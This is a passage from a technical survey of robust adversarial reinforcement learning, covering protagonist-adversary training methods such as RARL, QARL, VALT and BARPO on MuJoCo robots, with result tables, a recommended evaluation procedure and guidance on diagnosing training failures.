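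In the first row, the protagonist adjusts $x$ directly and cannot raise it above 1, and the adversary's gradient is almost zero, so the pair is nearly stationary for $J$. It is not nearly stationary for $\Phi$, whose slope in $x$ is $-2$. Training a new adversary would reveal that switching to the second action reduces the payoff from 3 to $-1$.

In the second row, the adversary is already at its best response and the protagonist's softmax gradient has vanished, so more adversary training changes nothing. One needs either gradient dominance with a usable constant or a new protagonist that starts from a less deterministic policy. Li and colleagues' theorem and the basic nested-loop guarantee both ensure only an approximate stationary point of $\Phi$.

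Zeng and colleagues' fixed-temperature theorem gives the result in the third row, an equilibrium of the regularised game. Reaching the best guarantee in the original game also requires a lower temperature or a bound on the effect of entropy.

No convergence theorem can establish that the disturbances in deployment match those in the game. Suppose the deployed environment contains a third disturbance, which gives the protagonist $-3$ for its first action and 0 for its second. The policy $x=1/3$ then earns $-1$ in the worst case. Had training included this disturbance, the protagonist could have guaranteed about $-0.43$ by playing its first action with probability $1/7$.

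## Training neural-network agents and testing them

Neural networks trained on sampled data rarely satisfy the assumptions in the previous section, so the evidence for training them against an adversary is mainly experimental. Most experiments use a few standard robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. Researchers repeat each training run with several random seeds because the same method can succeed with one seed and fail with another.

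### The original alternating scheme

In each training iteration, Pinto and colleagues updated the protagonist's policy $N_\mu$ times against a fixed adversary, then updated the adversary's policy $N_\nu$ times against the fixed protagonist. They trained both players with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy.

They trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without. In tests without disturbances, the adversarially trained policies had a higher mean return on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and a swimming robot. The best adversarially trained policy also scored higher than the best policy trained without an adversary on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and the swimmer (354 against 358). The higher mean on those last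 two tasks must therefore come from fewer bad runs.

Pinto and colleagues also froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies performed better, but this test favours them because the new adversary pushes at the same points on the body as the one they trained with. They also performed better without an adversary when body mass and friction changed, which is more independent evidence of robustness.

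The adversaries learned sensible attacks. When a cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have let the cart slow down and recover.

Pinto and colleagues motivated the adversary with conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst environments (the worst 10%, for example). Training against an adversary also makes bad outcomes more common, but maximising the return against the worst adversary is a different objective from maximising that average. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pan, Seita and colleagues later modelled risk explicitly to avoid catastrophic behaviour.

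The alternating scheme has no convergence guarantee and can destabilise even a linear system, as the previous section showed. Researchers have since tried to make it more reliable by changing either the updates or the adversary.

### Adding noise to the parameters

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, added random noise to both players' updates:

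$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\hat g_\theta+\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi,\qquad\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\hat g_\phi+\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi'.$$

Here $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent standard normal vectors. With a fixed objective, such updates eventually sample parameters from a distribution that favours good ones. MixedNE-LD is designed to find an equilibrium between two such distributions, so it randomises over networks rather than actions.

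Kamalaruban and colleagues motivate the noise with a small game, $f=\theta^2\phi^2-\theta\phi$. Its equilibrium is $(0,0)$, but every point with $\theta\phi=0.5$ is also stationary. They prove that gradient descent-ascent with vanishingly small steps gets stuck on this curve if it starts with $\theta\phi>0.5$. They also prove that two updates of the noisy method from the curve reduce the expected value of $\theta\phi$. They describe this as getting closer to equilibrium, but the expected squared distance from equilibrium, $\theta^2+\phi^2$, grows. From $\theta=\phi\approx0.71$ with $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the expected product falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the expected squared distance rises from 1 to at least 1.8. Their simulations, which use much less noise, do show the method leaving the curve.

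The main experiment used blended actions with $\alpha=0.1$, eight MuJoCo tasks, five seeds and 500,000 simulation steps. MixedNE-LD had higher returns than descent-ascent and an extragradient method on body masses absent from training. It also worked on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' robust agent had struggled.

MixedNE-LD had some advantages in the comparison. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried 24 noise settings per task for their own method and six for each of the others. MixedNE-LD's inner loop also grows from one update to 15 during training. With one outer update per simulation step, this makes about 4.7 million gradient updates instead of 500,000.

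They then removed the adversary and the inner loop but kept the noise, and reported that performance did not drop. Most of the benefit in these tests may therefore come from the noise. Its size halves about every 14,000 updates, so it mainly affects early exploration. The final agent is a single deterministic network, although the method searches for a distribution over networks.

### Starting with a nearly random adversary

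Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, made the adversary easy to beat at first. Their method, QARL, starts with a high adversary temperature $\tau_a$, which makes the adversary act almost at random, and lowers it as the protagonist improves. Both players use soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic to predict returns including entropy bonuses. SAC is off-policy, so it also learns from data that earlier policies collected.

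QARL draws $\tau_a$ from a gamma distribution $p_\omega$. After each iteration, it moves this distribution towards a target $p^*$ with a mean of 0.001 by solving

$$\min_\omega \mathrm{KL}(p_\omega\,\|\,p^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{p_\omega}[J]\ge\xi,\quad\mathrm{KL}(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\omega_{\text{old}}})\le\epsilon.$$

The first constraint stops the temperature from falling if the protagonist's return would drop below a threshold $\xi$. If $\xi$ is too high, the adversary stays partly random and the protagonist trains for average disturbances, so the final temperature matters when interpreting the results.

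Reddi and colleagues tested agents on 15 MuJoCo tasks with 10 seeds. They froze each protagonist and trained a fresh adversary against it. In separate tests, they varied physical parameters such as mass and friction. Compared with ordinary SAC, QARL improved the robustness score by 48.7% and the performance score by 4.2%. The other adversarial methods changed the robustness score by −3.3% to +20% and lowered the performance score by 5.7% to 18%.

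The paper's plots show performance against the fresh adversary, though the text also refers to nominal performance. If the performance score also measures performance against the fresh adversary, ordinary SAC resisted new adversaries better than all the adversarial methods except QARL. Reddi and colleagues deliberately used very strong forces, which they say hindered the other methods' learning.

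One of the weaker methods used the same kind of schedule to raise the adversary's maximum force instead of lowering its temperature. In a maze with side winds, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg while walking with the others. It withstood winds four times as strong as those in training. The robot trained with Pinto and colleagues' scheme settled on a poor policy.

### Keeping the task solvable

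A strong adversary can make a task impossible, and the protagonist then has nothing to learn from. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, gave the adversary a different objective to prevent this:

$$\max_\phi\;\big[-w\,J(\theta,\phi)+(1-w)\,V^*(\phi)\big].$$

Here $V^*(\phi)$ is the highest return any protagonist could get against this adversary. A third agent, trained alongside the other two, provides an estimate of it. The game is zero-sum at $w=1$, while at $w=0.5$ the adversary maximises the protagonist's regret, which is the difference between $V^*(\phi)$ and the protagonist's actual return.

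For example, suppose the adversary can choose an open road, a tight merge or a blocked lane. The best possible returns are 10, 8 and 0, and the current protagonist gets 9, 2 and 0. A zero-sum adversary chooses the blocked lane. An adversary that maximises regret chooses the tight merge, where the protagonist could gain 6, and any $w$ between about 0.22 and 0.8 leads to the same choice. Once the protagonist has mastered the merge, the adversary has to look for another scenario where the protagonist can still improve.

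Because the players no longer have opposite objectives, the protagonist has to consider how the adversary will react. In a zero-sum game, Danskin's theorem makes this unnecessary. Here the gradient has a second term:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}.$$

Computing $d\phi^*/d\theta$ requires second derivatives of the adversary's objective. For an adversary with 5,000 parameters, these form a matrix with 25 million entries. Huang and colleagues leave faster approximations to future work.

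In their highway-merging task, the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. The zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane after about 20 iterations, and the protagonist's return stayed at its minimum for the rest of training. With $w=0.5$, the protagonist learned to merge and then move to the far lane, and it coped with a wide range of driving styles.

In a lunar-landing task, the adversary delayed the protagonist's commands by up to 10 steps. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, but 0.6 made the agent too cautious. Huang and colleagues show results only for delays of up to four steps because every method did badly with longer ones.

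Both experiments used five seeds, and neither tested the trained agents against a new adversary. A protagonist trained this way does not maximise its worst-case return, so the method suits users who would rather exclude impossible situations than prepare for them.

### Deriving the adversary from the protagonist's critic

Training a second policy takes a lot of extra simulation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this extra simulation when the adversary corrupts observations.

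When the true state is $s$ and the adversary displays $\tilde s$, the protagonist acts as if it were in $\tilde s$. Its critic $Q(s,a)$ can predict the return from those actions in $s$. If this prediction accounts for the adversary's interference at every later step, it includes the long-term damage, so the adversary does not need its own critic.

The method, virtual alternative training (VALT), penalises the adversary for moving away from a reference distribution $p$, which is uniform over the allowed observations. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau_a$, the best adversary is

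$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\propto p(\tilde s\mid s)\exp\big(-V(s,\tilde s)/\tau_a\big),$$

where $V(s,\tilde s)$ is the protagonist's expected value in $s$ after seeing $\tilde s$, including its entropy bonus. This is the quantal response formula from the section on entropy, with displayed states as actions.

VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate this distribution. VALT-EPS instead follows the critic's gradient to search for the most harmful observation. It uses that observation with a fixed probability and otherwise picks an allowed one at random. Both versions learn from stored data and need no extra simulation.

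Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge when the protagonist is fixed, and that the protagonist improves when the adversary is fixed. Neither result shows that the protagonist and adversary converge when both change.

Choosing what the protagonist sees while it collects data is difficult in practice. Using only corrupted observations worked on HalfCheetah, but on Ant it made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training broke down. An even mix of clean and corrupted observations generally worked.

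### Regularisation without a trained adversary

A simpler approach adds a smoothness penalty, which penalises the policy when its action probabilities change sharply under small changes in the observation. The penalty is motivated by Zhang and colleagues' bound on the effect of corrupted observations, described in the section on perturbations. It requires no second policy or extra simulation, but it does not directly account for how current actions affect later risk. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one that is safer in fog. A smoothness penalty steadies the traveller's steps on the narrow bridge, but does not directly encourage taking the wide one.

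Nakanishi and colleagues compared the two approaches by testing each agent under eight attacks, ranging from random noise to adversaries trained specifically against that agent. The table shows each agent's average return under its most damaging attack. PPO is related to TRPO and is on-policy, meaning it learns only from fresh data. The alternating version pairs a SAC protagonist with a PPO adversary.

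| Task | SAC | SAC with penalty | PPO with penalty | SAC, alternating | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 2,839 | 1,823 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 1,528 | 3,198 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 281 | 1,343 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | 3,196 | −354 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

VALT clearly does best on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, the simple penalty has the highest score, although its lead of 199 over VALT-SOFT is well within the sampling error of 20 test episodes. On Ant, PPO with the penalty scores highest, but it used 10 million simulation steps, compared with 3 million for VALT. Nakanishi and colleagues write that VALT outperforms SAC with the penalty, and it does so on three of the four tasks.

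The methods also overlap, because VALT used the smoothness penalty on every task except Walker2d. Its results on the other three tasks therefore show the benefit of adding a derived adversary to the penalty, not of replacing the penalty with the adversary.

The alternating version did worse than the penalty alone on three tasks, even though it used 5 to 10 million more simulation steps. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the players' learning speeds are hard to balance, and that VALT's softer adversary makes training more stable. Their table gives results only for the median seed of each method, so it doesn't show how much they vary between training runs.

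On HalfCheetah, robust training lowered the clean return from 10,985 for ordinary SAC to 6,350 with the penalty and about 6,000 with either version of VALT. On the other three tasks, both versions of VALT stayed within 5% of ordinary SAC or exceeded it.

### Robust policies with low returns

An adversarially trained agent can also get stuck at a policy that is robust but performs poorly everywhere. Li and colleagues studied this problem for corrupted observations that never change the best action. In this setting, the ordinary optimal policy is already robust (see the section on perturbations), so there is no unavoidable trade-off between robustness and performance.

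In practice, they found a large one. They compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary on four MuJoCo tasks. The last column shows what fraction of episodes would have to contain full-strength attacks, with the rest clean, for the robust agent to have the higher average return.

| Task | Clean return, ordinary | Clean return, robust | Worst return, ordinary | Worst return, robust | Break-even attack rate |
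|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 44% |

The robust agents are worth using only if attacks are very common or a single failure is very harmful. Li and colleagues measure robustness by the percentage of return lost under attack. The robust Ant agent loses only about 4%, but it starts from a clean return that is less than a third of the ordinary agent's.

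One attack on the robust Hopper agent raised its average return from 2,101 to 3,156. If corrupted observations can improve an agent's behaviour that much, its policy is probably far from optimal.

Li and colleagues argue that the strongest adversary adds valleys to the objective, and that gradient ascent gets stuck at "sticky" stationary points beside them. A one-step example shows how this can happen. Suppose the protagonist's action is the observed position plus a parameter $\theta$, so shifting the observation has the same effect as shifting $\theta$. The clean return rises with $\theta$ except for a deep, V-shaped dip 0.1 wide, which the learner can jump over because its steps are 0.3 long. If the adversary can shift the observation by up to 0.2 in either direction, the robust objective has a dip 0.5 wide, with a flat bottom 0.4 wide where the learner has no gradient to follow. With a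 maximum shift of 0.05, the dip is only 0.2 wide, and the learner can still cross it.

Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, also controls the adversary's strength, adjusting it so that the protagonist can keep improving. It combines ordinary and adversarial training in a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another, and leaves the best robust policy unchanged. They report that BARPO consistently achieves higher returns than training against the strongest adversary, both with and without attacks.

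VALT's results support the view that low clean returns often result from a failure in training. On Ant, with the same limit on the adversary, VALT-SOFT had a clean return of 6,719 and a worst return of 2,757, both well above those of Li and colleagues' robust agent. But the two papers used different training methods, so the adversary's strength may not be the main cause of the difference.

### A test procedure

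These experiments suggest the following procedure for testing a robust agent:

1. Before training, fix the adversary's budget and the range of physical parameters to test. Train every method with at least five seeds, and preferably ten, and give each the same number of tuning trials. Count the adversary's simulation steps as well as the protagonist's.
2. Include an ordinary agent with an entropy bonus. If the adversary corrupts observations, also include an agent with a smoothness penalty.
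3. Freeze each protagonist and measure its clean return.
4. Train several fresh adversaries against it at zero temperature, using at least two learning algorithms and several starting points. Continue until more training does no further damage.
5. Add some cheap attacks, such as random disturbances and a search that follows the critic's gradient.
6. Run the most damaging attack again on new episodes and report that return as the worst case.
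7. Remove the adversary and vary the physical parameters together, for example mass and friction from half to one and a half times their normal values. Report the average and the lowest return.
8. Repeat the attack with budgets between zero and twice the training budget to find where the agent starts to fail.
9. At a few points during training, freeze both players and measure the variance of each player's gradient estimate.

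The learning algorithm used in step 4 can change the result greatly. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, an agent trained by PPO with the smoothness penalty had a return of 4,101 against an adversary trained with PPO, but only 293 against one trained with SAC. On Hopper, the PPO adversary was the stronger one, and the agent's return was 1,528 against it and 3,686 against the SAC adversary. Testing with only one of the two algorithms would have made one of these agents look more robust than it was.

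The low-compute attacks in step 5 are sometimes the most damaging. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had a return of at least 5,216 against every trained adversary, but only 4,647 against a search that used VALT-EPS's own critic.

Step 6 uses new episodes to remove selection bias. If eight attacks do equal damage and each estimate has a standard error of 100, the lowest estimate will be about 140 too low on average.

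More test episodes cannot replace more seeds, because training runs often differ more than episodes do. If the standard deviation between seeds is 600, two methods with five seeds each have to differ by about 875 to be distinguishable in a standard 95% test. With ten seeds each, the required difference is about 560. Reporting every seed separately is also useful, since an average can hide one agent that fails completely.

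The task also affects how much a robust method can improve on an ordinary agent. On Hopper, ordinary SAC lost only 7% of its return under the worst of Nakanishi and colleagues' attacks, which left little to improve. But Li and colleagues' ordinary agent lost 97% on Hopper with the same limit on the adversary. A robust method can therefore look much better only because the ordinary agent it is compared with is weak.

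For step 9, an off-policy method needs fresh, independent trajectories, because batches drawn from the same stored data share many steps and make the gradient variance look too low. The measured variance also doesn't reflect errors in the critic, which bias the gradient. Comparing the critic's predictions with the returns the two frozen players get, including entropy bonuses, helps detect these errors.

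### Signs of failure and their likely causes

If the return rises and falls repeatedly during training, the players may be cycling. To check, one can save both players at regular intervals and test every saved protagonist against every saved adversary. If recent protagonists beat the latest adversary but lose to older ones, they have lost earlier defences. Training against a mixture of old and new adversaries, raising the temperature or taking smaller steps may help. If newer protagonists do at least as well as older ones against all the saved adversaries, the swings more likely come from noisy gradients or an adversary that adapts too slowly to the protagonist.

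An adversary has collapsed if the protagonist earns about as much reward against it as against random disturbances of the same size. The adversary's policy may have become almost deterministic too early, its budget may be too small for its gradient to be distinguished from noise, or its critic may be inaccurate. Restarting the adversary from a nearly random policy tests the first explanation. A very robust protagonist can produce the same symptom, but one should conclude this only if newly trained adversaries also fail against it.

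The opposite problem is an adversary so strong that the protagonist's return drops to its minimum and stays there, as in the highway task. This is especially likely when rewards are sparse, because a protagonist that never reaches one gets no information about how to improve. Reddi and colleagues found that the methods without a curriculum did notably badly on a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards. A smaller initial budget, a higher adversary temperature or a regret objective can keep the task learnable.

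Some agents are robust only to the adversary they trained with, so their return is high at the end of training but falls sharply against a new adversary. The training adversary may have been too weak, or the protagonist may have learned to exploit patterns in its behaviour. Training the adversary for longer helps in the first case. Training against several different adversaries helps in the second, because the protagonist gains less from exploiting any one of them. If the agent resists new adversaries but fails when mass or friction changes, the adversary's allowed actions probably do not cover those changes.

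A low clean return can mean that the budget is too large, that too much of the training data is corrupted, or that training has stopped at a poor stationary point. One way to check is to train a new agent, starting from a well-trained ordinary one and gradually raising the adversary's budget to the same final level. If the new agent does better both with and without attacks, the old one had stopped at a poor stationary point. If several such attempts all reach a similar clean return, robustness at that budget may really require a lower clean return, and the remaining question is whether the agent needs to withstand disturbances that strong.
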